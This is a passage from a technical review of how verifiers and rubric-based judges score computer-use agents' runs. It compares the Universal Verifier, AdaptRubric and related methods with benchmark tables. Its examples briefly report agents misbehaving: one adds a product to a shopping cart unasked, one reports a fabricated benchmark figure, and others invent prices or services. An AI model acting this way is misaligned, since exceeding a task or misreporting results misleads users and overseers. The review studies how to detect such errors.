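Penalizing the same error under two criteria matters only when points are added up. Under WebJudge or CUAJudge, a run fails whether it misses one key point or two, so dependent criteria don't change the verdict. Phantom criteria are more dangerous under that rule, because missing a single one fails the run. When points are added up, a run that earns all $m$ real points can miss up to $m/4$ phantom points and still score at least 0.8.

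### The rubric comes before the run

An early version of the Universal Verifier wrote and scored the rubric in a single model call. Rosset and colleagues found that the model wrote criteria that were lenient enough for the agent to satisfy, or that matched what the agent had done instead of what the task required. In the VS Code example, where the failed run showed 50 in a related option, the model might write "an editor option is set to 50", which that run would satisfy.

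The current version writes the rubric from the task alone, before the scoring model is given the agent's run. The criteria therefore have to cover whatever the agent might do, including valid routes the writer didn't foresee. This favours criteria about results, such as the final value of a setting, over criteria about particular menus or buttons.

Unwanted side effects are an exception, because a rubric can't list every way a task might go wrong. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor on Amazon and AutoZone, but the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. No criterion covered this. To catch such actions, the Universal Verifier checks for them after the run and can add a criterion. More serious side effects lower the process score more, and the outcome is almost always a failure.

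CUAJudge handles the same problem with its general ban on changes that the task doesn't require. The ban needs no new criteria after the run, but it doesn't distinguish an unwanted purchase from a harmless change to the zoom level. For an agent working in someone's documents, a strict rule may still be safer, because a small unrequested edit can be hard to notice later.

### Conditions that only the run can settle

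Some instructions contain an alternative. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or regular ones if the shop has no organic ones. The model has no information about which case will apply when it writes the rubric. If the rubric required both purchases, a run could satisfy it only by buying blueberries twice.

The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional. After the run, it uses the screenshots to decide whether each condition was met. If a condition wasn't met, the verifier removes that criterion from $\mathcal{A}$, which removes its points from both the numerator and the denominator of the process score.

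A task involving the airline AirAsia shows the effect. The user asks how much it costs to select a window seat on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi on November 24, returning on November 27. If no flights are available, the agent should report that. The rubric has three criteria, and the last counts only if direct flights exist for both legs:

| Criterion | Points earned |
|---|---:|
| Run the specified search on AirAsia | 2/2 |
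| Determine whether direct flights are available on both legs | 7/7 |
| Report the cost of a window seat (conditional) | 1/4 |
| **Total** | **10/13 = 0.77** |

Direct flights existed, so the last criterion counts and the run scores just below 0.8. Without that criterion, the score would be 9/9, or 1.0, which would be right for an agent that searched properly, found none and told the user. If the criterion counted even when there were no direct flights, that agent would get no points on it, because there would be no price to find, and would fail with 9/13, or 0.69.

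The verifier therefore has to judge both the condition and the criterion correctly. If it misread the screenshots and wrongly dropped the seat cost criterion, the actual run's score would rise from 0.77 to 1.0, and the run would pass without properly answering the user's question.

The weights in this rubric are open to criticism. The user asked about the cost of a seat, but that criterion carries only 4 of 13 points, while availability carries 7. With one more point for cost, the run would have scored 11/13, or 0.85, and passed the 0.8 threshold with half marks on what the user asked. Conditional criteria don't solve this problem. The threshold gives a sensible result only if the weights reflect what matters to the user, which is a good reason to judge the outcome separately.

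### How much the rubric matters

Rosset and colleagues estimate, from what they call anecdotal evidence, that good rubric design alone produced about half of the gain in kappa while they were developing the Universal Verifier. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7 after 32 experiments over three weeks, so half of the gain would be roughly 0.35. However, they introduced the changes gradually, and the contribution of each may depend on which others were already in place. They also measured progress on the same 140 runs throughout, so some of the improvement may be specific to those runs.

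A more controlled comparison varies the models that write and score the rubric. In one test, each model wrote its own rubrics and then scored the runs. In another, every model scored the runs with rubrics written by GPT-5.2. The table shows how well the outcome verdicts matched the human labels:

| Scoring model | Kappa, own rubrics | Kappa, GPT-5.2's rubrics | FPR, own rubrics | FPR, GPT-5.2's rubrics |
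|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.54 | 36% | 34% |
| o4-mini | 0.59 | 0.66 | 15% | 7% |
| o3 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |

GPT-5.2 reached a kappa of 0.68 and marked none of the failed runs as passed. Its rubrics helped o4-mini and GPT-5.1 but made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and two other models did slightly worse with them. GPT-4o's main weakness therefore seems to be how it scores runs against a rubric. When all the models scored with GPT-5.2's rubrics, kappa still ranged from 0.54 to 0.74. Changing the rubric writer shifted each model's kappa by much less than that.

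The FPR improved more consistently, falling for five of the six models when they used GPT-5.2's rubrics and staying the same for o3, but the counts are small. For o4-mini, the rates correspond to about four wrongly passed runs instead of nine. Its FNR stayed at 25%, so those five or so runs account for the whole gain in kappa.

The process score, which comes directly from the rubric's points, depended more on who wrote the rubric. GPT-5.2's rubrics raised the six models' process kappa by about 0.045 on average, and their outcome kappa by less than 0.02. For o3, process kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.52 while outcome kappa didn't change.

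These results don't contradict the estimate that rubric design produced half of the development gain, because the comparison changes the model that writes the rubric but keeps the rules for writing it. A weaker model may do reasonably well when instructed to avoid phantom and dependent criteria. Measuring what the rules contribute would require removing them one at a time while keeping the writer and scorer fixed, which the published comparisons don't do.

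Text models show a similar pattern. Gunjal and colleagues compared six models that wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the models trained with those rubrics scored between 31.1% and 34.2% on HealthBench. Giving one of the rubric writers, o3-mini, the reference answers raised the score from 32.4% to 35.9%. This 3.5-point gain is slightly larger than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of the six writers. The task information given to the rubric writer may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

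Random variation also limits what such comparisons can show. With identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's outcome kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71, which Rosset and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model generates rubrics. That 0.07 difference is as large as o4-mini's gain from using GPT-5.2's rubrics, and the table gives no error bars.

The AI research agent improving the prompts ran into this problem too. Its rule was to keep a change only if kappa improved and the FPR didn't rise. After one change gave a high kappa, it rejected the next two because they scored lower. It then reran the verifier unchanged and got a kappa of 0.64, so the earlier result had been partly luck. The agent then reinstated one of the two changes it had rejected.

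Rubrics written in advance avoid this variation between runs of the same task. WebTailBench, a benchmark for web agents, includes such rubrics, and Microsoft revised them for all 609 tasks for the benchmark's second version.

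## Combining a rubric for the type of task with checks for the instruction

A model that writes a new rubric for every instruction must work out the same checks each time, such as whether an edit was saved, a message was sent, or all matching files were deleted. AdaptRubric, a method by Xiong and colleagues, instead reuses a stored rubric for each type of task. For each new instruction, it adds at most two short cues about details the stored rubric might miss.

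### A bank of eight rubrics

To build the bank, Xiong and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3.5-122B on AndroidWorld and on MobileWorld, another benchmark for phone agents. They kept 116 runs from each. The benchmarks' own programs labelled 90 of these 232 runs as successes and 142 as failures. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised what separated the successes from the failures and grouped the results by type of task. When a judgment based on a rubric disagreed with a run's label, the model revised the rubric. The bank then stayed fixed in all the experiments.

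| Type of task | One mistake that the rubric warns about |
|---|---|
| Answer a question from the screen | The content is right but not in the requested format |
| Create or modify something | The judge invents a requirement, such as a file name |
| Delete or clean up | The agent deletes one item when the user asked for all |
| Send or share something | The message is still on the compose screen |
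| Move or copy content | The agent reads the source but leaves the destination empty |
| Change a setting or go to a page | The agent reaches the right page but leaves it before the end |
| Complete several independent goals | The judge considers only the most visible goal |
| Anything else | The judge infers success from a confident answer |

These types describe the result the user wants, regardless of the application. Writing a note on a phone and formatting a spreadsheet cell on a desktop both count as creating or modifying something. Xiong and colleagues could therefore build a bank entirely from phone runs and apply it to desktop software and websites.

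Each entry has four parts. The one for creating or modifying something reads roughly as follows:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Verification steps | Collect only the properties that the instruction states. Check that the end state reflects them and that the agent did not stop partway through the edit. |
| Common pitfalls | Inventing requirements about file names, folders, confirmation messages or the path through the interface. Applying only some of the required properties. Ending with an editor or form still open and the change not committed. |
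| Special rules | Accept any valid way of saving unless the instruction specifies one. Ignore properties that the instruction doesn't mention. |
| Output format | Give a score of 0 or 1, state whether the evidence is sufficient, and name any kind of evidence that is missing. |

The entry guards against phantom criteria and omissions, but it contains nothing about any particular task, so a judge given the instruction to set a line length of 50 still has to work out which properties matter.

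### Adding the cues

A model called the router assigns each new instruction to a task type, using a short description of each type. If several types fit, it should choose the one that matches the outcome the user cares about most. Steps towards the same goal count as one goal, so "open the display settings and turn on dark mode" is a single change of setting.

A second model, the cue generator, receives the instruction, the chosen type and the most important items from its rubric. It returns one or two sentences of at most 40 words each, or no cue at all if the rubric already covers the task. If $R_c$ is the rubric for the type and $R_f$ the list of cues, the complete rubric is

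$$\mathcal{R} = R_c \oplus R_f, \qquad |R_f| \le 2,$$

where $\oplus$ means that the cues follow the rubric as a separate block. The generator's prompt sets these rules for a cue:

- It must rest on an explicit phrase, value or constraint in the instruction.
- It must help the judge tell a plausible partial completion from a success.
- It must not add requirements, such as staying in the app or showing a confirmation message.
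- It must avoid words such as "exactly" and "all" unless the instruction uses them.
- It should name the evidence that would count, and may demand the final screenshot only if the user asked for a visible end state.
- It should begin softly, for example with "Pay attention to whether".

In the VS Code task, the router would probably pick the type for settings and pages, because its description includes configuring a preference. That rubric requires the judge to check the final state but doesn't mention the difference between user and workspace settings. A useful cue, with the option and scope taken from the instruction, might be "Pay attention to whether 50 is the value of the line-length option in the User settings, and not of a related option".

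The cues direct the judge's attention and are not extra conditions for passing. A run shouldn't fail just because the judge can't confirm a cue from the screenshots, but visible evidence that clearly contradicts a cue is a strong sign of failure. If the final state clearly satisfies what the user wanted, the judge should lean towards a pass even when a cue is visually ambiguous.

This treatment limits the harm from a badly written cue, which could cause a good run to fail under WebJudge's stricter rule. However, it may also give a real requirement too little weight. For example, if the screenshots show the line-length option set to 50 but cut off the tab that would show the scope, the judge may pass the run even though the user specified the scope.

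The judge can check more than two details despite the limit of two cues. A calendar event, for example, may have a title, date, time, duration and place. The judge has the full instruction, and the rubric for creating something requires it to collect every stated property. The cues are for the details it is most likely to miss.

### "Hello, World!" in the wrong place

Xiong and colleagues illustrate the method with a run in Markor, a text editor for Android. The user wants "Hello, World!" at the top of a note that already contains a reminder to water the plants. The agent opens the right note but types the phrase below the reminder, and the run is labeled a failure.

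| Verifier | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | Success | Describes the phrase as the first line of the note |
| OS-Themis | Success | Describes the phrase as the first line, followed by the old text |
| Task-type rubric alone | Success | Finds that the note changed and the phrase is visible |
| Cues alone | Success | Has the cue about placement but misreads the order |
| Both together | Failure | Sees the reminder first and the phrase below it |

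ZeroGUI and OS-Themis both described the phrase as the first line, so they considered placement but misread the screen, although Xiong and colleagues conclude that they checked the content and missed the placement. The version with only the cues made the same mistake as the two verifiers. Of the four wrong verdicts, only the one from the task-type rubric alone clearly fits the explanation that a criterion was missing. The complete rubric may have helped the judge read the screen more carefully, but each version gave only one verdict, so chance could also explain the difference.

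Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Themis*, show what appears to be the same run, with the same file name, reminder and typed text. OS-Themis correctly returns a failure. Its first pass also judged the phrase to be at the top, but a review step then flagged the cursor's position, the lack of a save and the capitalisation. The verdicts could differ because of a different backbone model or random variation, but not because of the ten-screenshot limit in the comparison by Xiong and colleagues, since the run has only seven steps.

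The review also shows that the agent typed "Hello, world!" with a small w and stopped in the open editor without a separate save action. A strict reader might fail the run on either point even if the phrase were at the top, so the example doesn't test placement alone. AdaptRubric's rubric for messages requires the literal text to match, but its rubric for creating and modifying does not. In this task, a check on capitalisation would have to come from a cue or the judge's own reading of the instruction.

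### The offline test

Li and colleagues built OGRBench from runs by eight agents on OSWorld, AndroidWorld, Windows Agent Arena, macOSArena and WebArena-Lite-v2. They took the labels from the programs in these benchmarks, so any errors in the programs carry over to the labels. The numbers of successful and failed runs are close to balanced on every platform except macOS, where even the best agent succeeded on fewer than 10% of the tasks.

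Xiong and colleagues gave every verifier at most ten screenshots per run, although the runs average about 20 steps. They compared AdaptRubric with ZeroGUI and OS-Themis on eight backbones. ZeroGUI took a majority vote here, which is less strict than the unanimous vote in its original version. The table gives F1 on all 1,409 runs:

| Backbone | ZeroGUI | OS-Themis | AdaptRubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
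| Qwen3-VL-4B | 81.6 | 73.5 | **84.3** |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.0 | 76.5 | **84.2** |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.9 | 75.5 | **85.1** |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.5 | 86.4 | **86.8** |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 84.8 | 82.8 | **86.6** |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85.8 | **89.6** | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4 | 81.5 | **90.6** |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.1 | 83.2 | **86.3** |
| **Mean** | 84.9 | 81.1 | **86.6** |

AdaptRubric beat ZeroGUI on every backbone, so its advantage is unlikely to be pure chance. But the advantage in accuracy is small, equal to about 24 of the 1,409 runs when averaged over the backbones. It is about three runs with Qwen3-VL-235B and about four with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table has no error bars, so these two results are best treated as ties.

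Showing ZeroGUI the last ten screenshots instead of the last two raised its mean F1 by 8.1 points, from 76.8 to 84.9. This gain is almost five times AdaptRubric's lead over the improved version.

The larger gap to OS-Themis comes mainly from recall, which averages 86.5% for AdaptRubric and 75.5% for OS-Themis. OS-Themis has slightly higher precision (88.0% against 86.8%). With Qwen3.6-27B as the backbone, OS-Themis's recall rises to 89.0% and it overtakes AdaptRubric. The reported precision and recall imply that, with this backbone, OS-Themis wrongly passed about 68 failed runs and AdaptRubric about 110, so OS-Themis would be the better choice for filtering training data if its cost were acceptable.

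The screenshot limit also puts OS-Themis at some disadvantage, because it is designed to pick evidence from the whole run. Li and colleagues tested it without this limit, and it reached an F1 of 87.2% with Qwen3-VL-235B, slightly above AdaptRubric's 86.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash it reached 84.9%, still well below AdaptRubric.

Xiong and colleagues also tested four other judges on the six Qwen models. AdaptRubric had the highest mean F1 (86.0%), followed by ZeroGUI (84.3%). But on Qwen3-VL-32B, AdaptRubric scored 85.1%, slightly below the judges from DigiRL (85.2%) and DistRL (85.8%), another system for training phone agents. Both of those judges use fixed prompts, so a task-specific rubric does not always help, even with the same backbone and number of screenshots.

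### Where the lead comes from

The lead over ZeroGUI is very uneven across platforms. These are the mean F1 scores over the eight backbones:

| Platform | Runs | ZeroGUI | OS-Themis | AdaptRubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ubuntu | 741 | 86.5 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Android | 188 | 82.6 | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| Windows | 213 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 80.1 |
| macOS | 77 | 88.6 | 71.6 | 88.7 |
| Web | 190 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 89.0 |

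AdaptRubric is more than four points ahead of ZeroGUI on Android and the web, but less than one point ahead on each desktop system. The Android result needs some caution because half of the runs used to build the bank came from AndroidWorld, which also supplied all of OGRBench's Android runs. The bank used as many AndroidWorld runs as the benchmark has tasks, apparently one per task, so Claude Opus 4.6 probably had access to an attempt at nearly every Android task in the test when it wrote the rubrics.

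This is a milder problem than training on the test set, because different agents produced the two sets of runs and the rubrics contain general advice, not answers to particular tasks. Leaving out Android would reduce AdaptRubric's mean lead in accuracy over ZeroGUI from 1.7 to about 1.1 points. The lead on the web can't come from this overlap, because the bank used no web runs. OS-Themis also beat ZeroGUI on Android without such a bank, so at least some of AdaptRubric's lead there probably has another cause.

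The overlap also affects AdaptRubric's run-selection test, which used AndroidWorld tasks, and its reinforcement learning experiment, which used MobileWorld. A bank built from different benchmarks would give a more reliable estimate of how well the method transfers.

AdaptRubric's lead over ZeroGUI could also come partly from the evidence each judge receives. AdaptRubric's prompt includes the agent's submitted answer, the text it typed and a list of its actions, while ZeroGUI judges mainly from screenshots. The submitted answer would help AdaptRubric on web and phone tasks that ask for information, whatever the rubric contains. AdaptRubric also selects screenshots around important actions, while ZeroGUI receives the last ten. Running ZeroGUI's prompt with AdaptRubric's inputs would separate the effect of the evidence from that of the criteria, but Xiong and colleagues don't report such a test.

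Their ablation, which removes parts of the rubric, gives more direct evidence. With Qwen3.5-122B as the judge, the results were:

| Rubric | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Task type and cues | 86.9 | 86.6 |
| Task type only | 84.9 | 84.6 |
| Cues only | 85.2 | 84.6 |
| Neither | 81.5 | 80.7 |

Using either half of the rubric alone raises F1 by 3.9 points over using neither, and adding the other half raises it by another 2.0. The second gain is smaller because the benefits of the two halves overlap. If they simply added up, the complete rubric would reach an F1 of 88.5%. Some overlap is expected because a general reminder to check every stated property and a cue about one of those properties can prevent the same mistake.

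The 5.9-point difference between the first and last rows may overstate the rubric's value. Xiong and colleagues say the last version relies only on the instruction and screenshots. If they removed the agent's answer and the list of actions along with the rubric, some of the drop comes from the missing evidence. The 2.0-point drops are probably more reliable estimates of what each half contributes.

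With the same backbone, ZeroGUI did slightly better than the bank alone or the cues alone, so adding only one of them to a good fixed prompt is unlikely to help much. Cues are easier to start with because they need no labelled runs. However, the ablation covers only one backbone, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how often the router picks the wrong type or how much those mistakes matter.

### What it costs

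AdaptRubric's accuracy is easier to appreciate alongside its cost. Xiong and colleagues measured the following on OGRBench, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the backbone:

| Verifier | F1 | Model calls per run | Tokens per run | Seconds per run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DigiRL | 80.8 | 1.00 | 16,600 | 1.46 |
| AdaptRubric | 84.2 | 3.00 | 19,100 | 1.56 |
| ZeroGUI | 83.0 | 3.98 | 71,100 | 2.20 |
| OS-Themis | 76.5 | 15.25 | 173,000 | 3.78 |

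Tokens are the small units in which a model processes text and images. AdaptRubric makes three calls but uses only 15% more tokens than DigiRL's single call, because the router and the cue generator receive only text and the judge alone receives screenshots. ZeroGUI sends its screenshots four times, so AdaptRubric uses about a quarter as many tokens, and it also reaches a slightly higher F1. The token savings may matter more in practice than the difference in F1.

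The times are total running time divided by the number of runs, so they measure throughput, and a single verdict can take much longer. Li and colleagues report an average of 117.6 seconds per run for OS-Themis. The figures for AdaptRubric leave out building the bank, which happens only once. If the complete rubric were also reused for repeated attempts at a task, each later attempt would need only the judging call.

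### Other ways to adapt the criteria

Ding (2026), in *AdaRubric*, describes a method with a similar name but a different purpose. A model writes five weighted dimensions of quality for a type of task, with a description of each score from 1 to 5. For tasks that chain several programming interfaces, they might include choosing the right interface, setting its parameters and recovering from errors. The judge scores every step of the run on each dimension and estimates how relevant the step is to it. If $\bar{s}_j$ is the average on dimension $j$ and $w_j$ its weight, the run's score is

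$$S(\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j \bar{s}_j.$$

A run can get a high average score despite a decisive mistake. In Ding's example, a run scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its overall score is 3.8, above the threshold of 3.5, although the reasoning failed. Ding therefore adds a filter that requires a minimum score on every dimension. But Ding reuses each rubric for a whole family of tasks, so the rubric may not mention details of a single instruction. An agent that skilfully changes the wrong VS Code option could still pass the filter if no dimension covers the requested option.

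On WebArena's web tasks, AdaRubric's scores correlated at 0.79 with human rankings. GPT-4o reached 0.64 when it judged runs directly, and 0.68 when it made as many calls as AdaRubric but used fixed dimensions such as helpfulness and fluency, so extra computation explains only a small part of the gain. In a separate ablation, a hand-written template for the domain reached 0.65, and dimensions generated for the task reached 0.72 even without weighting by relevance. These correlations measure how well the scores rank runs, so they can't be compared with AdaptRubric's F1, which measures whether individual verdicts are correct.

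Five experts also rated the completeness of the rubrics on a scale from 1 to 5. The generated rubrics scored 4.1, compared with 4.5 for rubrics written by experts and 1.6 for the generic dimensions. The generated rubrics sometimes missed specialised matters, such as how an agent should handle a CAPTCHA. AdaRubric also needs many model calls. A typical web run has about eight steps, so scoring each on five dimensions takes around 40 calls. When Ding examined 50 disagreements with the human ratings, the most common cause, at 32%, was long tasks with a yes-or-no goal, which are the tasks that need an outcome verifier.

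*CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) has a model write new criteria for every prompt before judging a chatbot's answer. One version produces the criteria and the judgment in a single call, while another writes the criteria first and then applies them to all the answers. The second version did better than the first on almost every part of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences. On the hardest chat questions, compared with an ordinary judge, CARMO raised accuracy from 80.4% to 82.4% with GPT-4o but lowered it from 79.9% to 78.0% with GPT-4.

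Gupta and colleagues support their approach with a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of numerical criteria, there is some possible measure of quality that doesn't correlate with any weighted sum of them. The proof constructs such a measure but doesn't show that real tasks resemble it, and they present it only as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail. They also acknowledge that the criteria in their own method can change each time the model generates them. AdaptRubric's stored rubrics avoid most of this variation, although the router's choice and the cues can still change.

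*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method developed for text answers that is closer to AdaptRubric's bank than to its cues. It learns one general rubric from pairs of answers in which people or a model preferred one to the other. For each pair, a model writes criteria that should explain the preference. A judge then applies the criteria, and if it picks the answer that wasn't preferred, the model revises them. A selection step removes criteria that are close in meaning to others. After 70 pairs, about 60 criteria remained, grouped under five headings.

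With this rubric, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, rose from 74.4% to 80.9%. Much of that benefit may not carry over to GUI agents. A rubric learned from conversations can reward clarity or factual accuracy, but whether an agent changed the right setting depends on the instruction and the state of the application. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) extends the idea to tasks with images and also has the judge reuse one learned rubric.

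Auto-Rubric also measures how much each criterion contributes by removing it and checking how far accuracy falls. Xiong and colleagues removed whole halves of AdaptRubric's rubric but not individual rules. Testing those rules one at a time on new labelled runs would show, for instance, whether the warning about invented file names prevents false negatives or only lengthens the prompt.

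## Finding the evidence for each criterion in a recorded run

A judge with a good rubric still has to find the screenshots that show whether the agent met each criterion. In one run from Rosset and colleagues, the agent had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. The last of the 14 screenshots shows how far the purchase got, but not which product the magazine recommended. A judge that receives only this screenshot could pass an agent that chose the wrong face wash.

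### How many screenshots to send

The simplest remedy is to send more of the run, as Xiong and colleagues did when they gave ZeroGUI's judge ten screenshots instead of two. Their averages over eight backbones show what changed:

| Screenshots | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last two | 79.1% | 84.9% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Last ten | 85.0% | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% |

The gain in F1 comes from recall. With ten screenshots, the judge passed about 99 more of the 700 successful runs, presumably because the extra screenshots showed evidence that the last two didn't. It also passed about 18 more of the failed runs, but precision stayed the same because correct passes rose in proportion.

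The true effect may be slightly larger than the overall F1 gain of about 8 points. The published results for one backbone, Qwen3.5-122B, are identical in both settings, which suggests an error or a reused run. Across the other seven backbones, F1 rose by about 9 points. The gain also varied by platform, from about 3 points on Android and the web to 11 on Ubuntu and 13 on macOS, perhaps because phone and web tasks more often end on a page that shows the result.

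Four other judges followed the same pattern. Most of them normally receive only the final screenshot or a few late ones. With ten screenshots, their recall rose by 9 to 17 points, and their precision changed by little more than a point at most.

More screenshots can also make a judge worse. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, selected 123 runs whose outcome could be determined from a single screenshot. They always gave the judge that screenshot and then added others from the same run. The judge, CUAJudge on Qwen3-VL-8B, read all the images in one call. As the number of images grew, F1 fell from 68% to 61% and precision from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly. Noise images that took up as much space did no harm, so the content of the extra screenshots, rather than the length of the input, seems to have misled the judge.

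The two experiments are compatible. In the first, a larger budget could add a decisive screenshot that the judge had been missing. In the second, the judge always had the decisive screenshot, so any others could only distract it. That experiment tested only one small model, and larger models may cope better with irrelevant screenshots.

Memory is a further limit. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, tried to give judges one frame for every step of a run. At a resolution of 720p, the frames didn't fit on a graphics card with 80 GB of memory, so they reduced them to 360p. The table shows accuracy with Qwen3-VL-8B as the backbone:

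| Judge's input | Resolution | Ubuntu | macOS and Windows |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Last screenshot and a short action list | 720p | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| First and last screenshots and a detailed action history | 720p | 58.5% | 78.2% |
| Every frame, ZeroGUI's prompt | 360p | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Every frame, another judge's prompt | 360p | 48.5% | 51.0% |

The judges that received every frame did worst. But they also had blurrier images and no action list, and the prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of screenshots. It does show that fitting in the whole run can make small text the judge needs unreadable.

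AdaptRubric keeps the first and last screenshots and those around important actions, such as typing text or submitting a form, up to a limit of ten. This rule requires no extra model calls, but it doesn't look for evidence on particular criteria, so it could easily omit the screenshot showing a price that the agent read without typing or submitting anything.

### Scoring screenshots against criteria

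The Universal Verifier selects screenshots separately for each criterion. A model looks at one screenshot at a time and scores its relevance to every criterion in the rubric. For a run with $T+1$ screenshots and $N$ criteria, the result is a relevance matrix

$$\mathbf{R} \in \mathbb{R}^{(T+1) \times N}.$$

These are some of the scores for the face wash run, whose screenshots are numbered from 0 to 13:

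| Criterion | Screenshot 6 | Screenshot 8 | Screenshot 9 | Screenshot 13 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Identify the recommended face wash | 6 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Find it on Amazon | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the purchase as far as the agent may go without permission | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The last screenshot is the best evidence for judging the purchase but doesn't help judge the recommendation. Rosset and colleagues note that later screenshots tend to concern later criteria, so high scores usually form a staircase.

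The verifier then keeps at most $k$ screenshots for each criterion, selected separately so that a requirement that appears on many screens doesn't crowd out one that appears only once. This could happen in WebJudge, which also ranks screenshots by relevance but does so for the task as a whole.

If a criterion has a screenshot scoring above 7, the verifier can ignore earlier ones scoring below 5. In the face wash run, this rule removes screenshot 9, which scored 0 for the purchase, from the evidence for that criterion. If several screenshots tie for the last places in the selection, the verifier keeps the later ones because they probably show the more recent state.

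The first rule applies only to earlier screenshots. If an agent sets the line length to 50 and later resets all its settings, the screenshot of the reset remains a candidate even with a low score. But it is left out if $k$ other screenshots score higher, so the selection can miss a late reversal when the scoring model underrates it.

After the selection, a model examines each chosen screenshot and notes what it shows about the criterion. If a screenshot matters for several criteria, one call covers them all. For the VS Code task, the model might note that the line-length field contains 50 and that the Workspace tab is selected. The verifier also checks the rubric's assumptions against the screenshots, such as whether the product the user asked for was available.

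### Comparing the agent's account with the screen

The Universal Verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the action history alone and once with the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues include the first pass because a model that has the screenshots may use them to fill in support for a claim that the agent made without any basis. Differences between the two scores point to claims that need a closer look, and the screenshots take precedence over the agent's account.

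In one task, the user wanted to know the main uses of an image-captioning model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and how it performed compared with other models. The agent opened the abstract of the model's research paper and reported a 6.2% improvement in CIDEr, a measure of how closely captions match those written by people, but the abstract gave 2.8%. The agent had found the right page and named the right measure, so the action history would look fine to a judge that didn't have the abstract's figure.

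The same care can be excessive. In the face wash run, the agent lost a point because its action history misspelled the brand "Cardon" as "Caron". A user who received the right product would hardly care, although the same misspelling in a search box could lead to the wrong product.

Rosset and colleagues give the judge five rules for comparing a claim with the screenshots:

| Case | Example | Result |
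|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the screen shows something else | The page has a booking calendar, but the agent says that online booking isn't possible | Fail |
| Fabrication: the claim has no basis | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot | Fail |
| Omission: the agent didn't look at everything it needed | It names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of the two divisions | Fail |
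| Supported inference from absence: a thorough search found nothing, and nothing suggests that the thing exists | No page offers booking, so the agent reports that there is none | Pass |
| Visual confirmation: the agent doesn't explain its answer, but the screen supports it | The user asked for female cardiologists, and the photos support the choice | Pass |

The CIDEr error is a contradiction. Fabrications can be harder to notice because they often sound plausible. One human annotator initially gave an agent credit for listing the services at several UPS parcel points, since they sounded like normal UPS services. After reading the verifier's reasoning, the annotator rechecked the screenshots and found that none showed these services.

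The line between an omission and a supported inference is less firm because it depends on whether the missing thing is "commonly known to exist", which the judge has to decide from its own background knowledge. That works for the second division of a hockey conference but less well for a small clinic whose booking page is on another site. The rule on visual confirmation is also flawed, because a photo is weak evidence of a doctor's gender and a written profile would be better.

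To identify either fabrication or supported inference, the judge must establish that something is absent, which it can't do from a few selected screenshots alone. If the selection omits the page that showed a price, a correct answer looks invented. The Universal Verifier reduces this risk by scoring every screenshot for relevance before discarding any, but its verdict then depends heavily on those scores.

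*EVIDENT* (2026), a method for testing whether GUI agents base their answers on what they saw, separates gathering evidence from judging even more strictly. In the first step, its judge only lists what the screenshots show, including text, prices, icons and selected options. It must not yet compare the run with the agent's final answer or decide whether the task succeeded. The agent's thoughts count as evidence only if the screen shows the same information.

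### What the search costs

Rosset and colleagues give the number of model calls for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, keeping at most five screenshots per criterion:

| Step | Model calls |
|---|---:|
| Write the rubric, check it for dependencies and score it from the action history | 3 |
| Score the relevance of each screenshot | 47 |
| Extract evidence from the ten screenshots selected | 10 |
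| Resolve conditions, check the rubric's assumptions, rescore with images, look for side effects and judge the outcome | 5 |
| **Total** | **65** |

Almost three quarters of the calls are for relevance scores. The verifier can run these in parallel and use a cheaper model for them, which reduces the delay. Each screenshot still adds calls, as does repeating the final scoring steps to take a vote. By comparison, AdaptRubric needs three calls per run.

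It is less clear how much the extra calls improve accuracy. Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's lead over older judges to its screenshot scoring. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge reads up to 30 screenshots in one call. When they switched it to GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses, its kappa on the expert-labelled runs rose from 0.31 to 0.43, still well below the Universal Verifier's 0.64. The model alone therefore doesn't explain the lead. But the two verifiers also differ in their rubrics and scoring rules, and none of the published tests removes only the relevance matrix.

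### Milestones and a reviewer

OS-Themis divides the run itself. A model called the Selector reads the instruction and the run, then picks out milestones, the intermediate states the agent had to reach. For taking a photo, these might be opening the camera preview and capturing the picture. Each milestone has a step number, a description of the expected change and a reason it matters.

A second model, the Verifier, checks one milestone at a time. It receives the action, the agent's notes, and the screenshots from before and after the step, and decides whether the expected change happened. If not, it explains what is missing, such as a confirmation dialog that never appeared.

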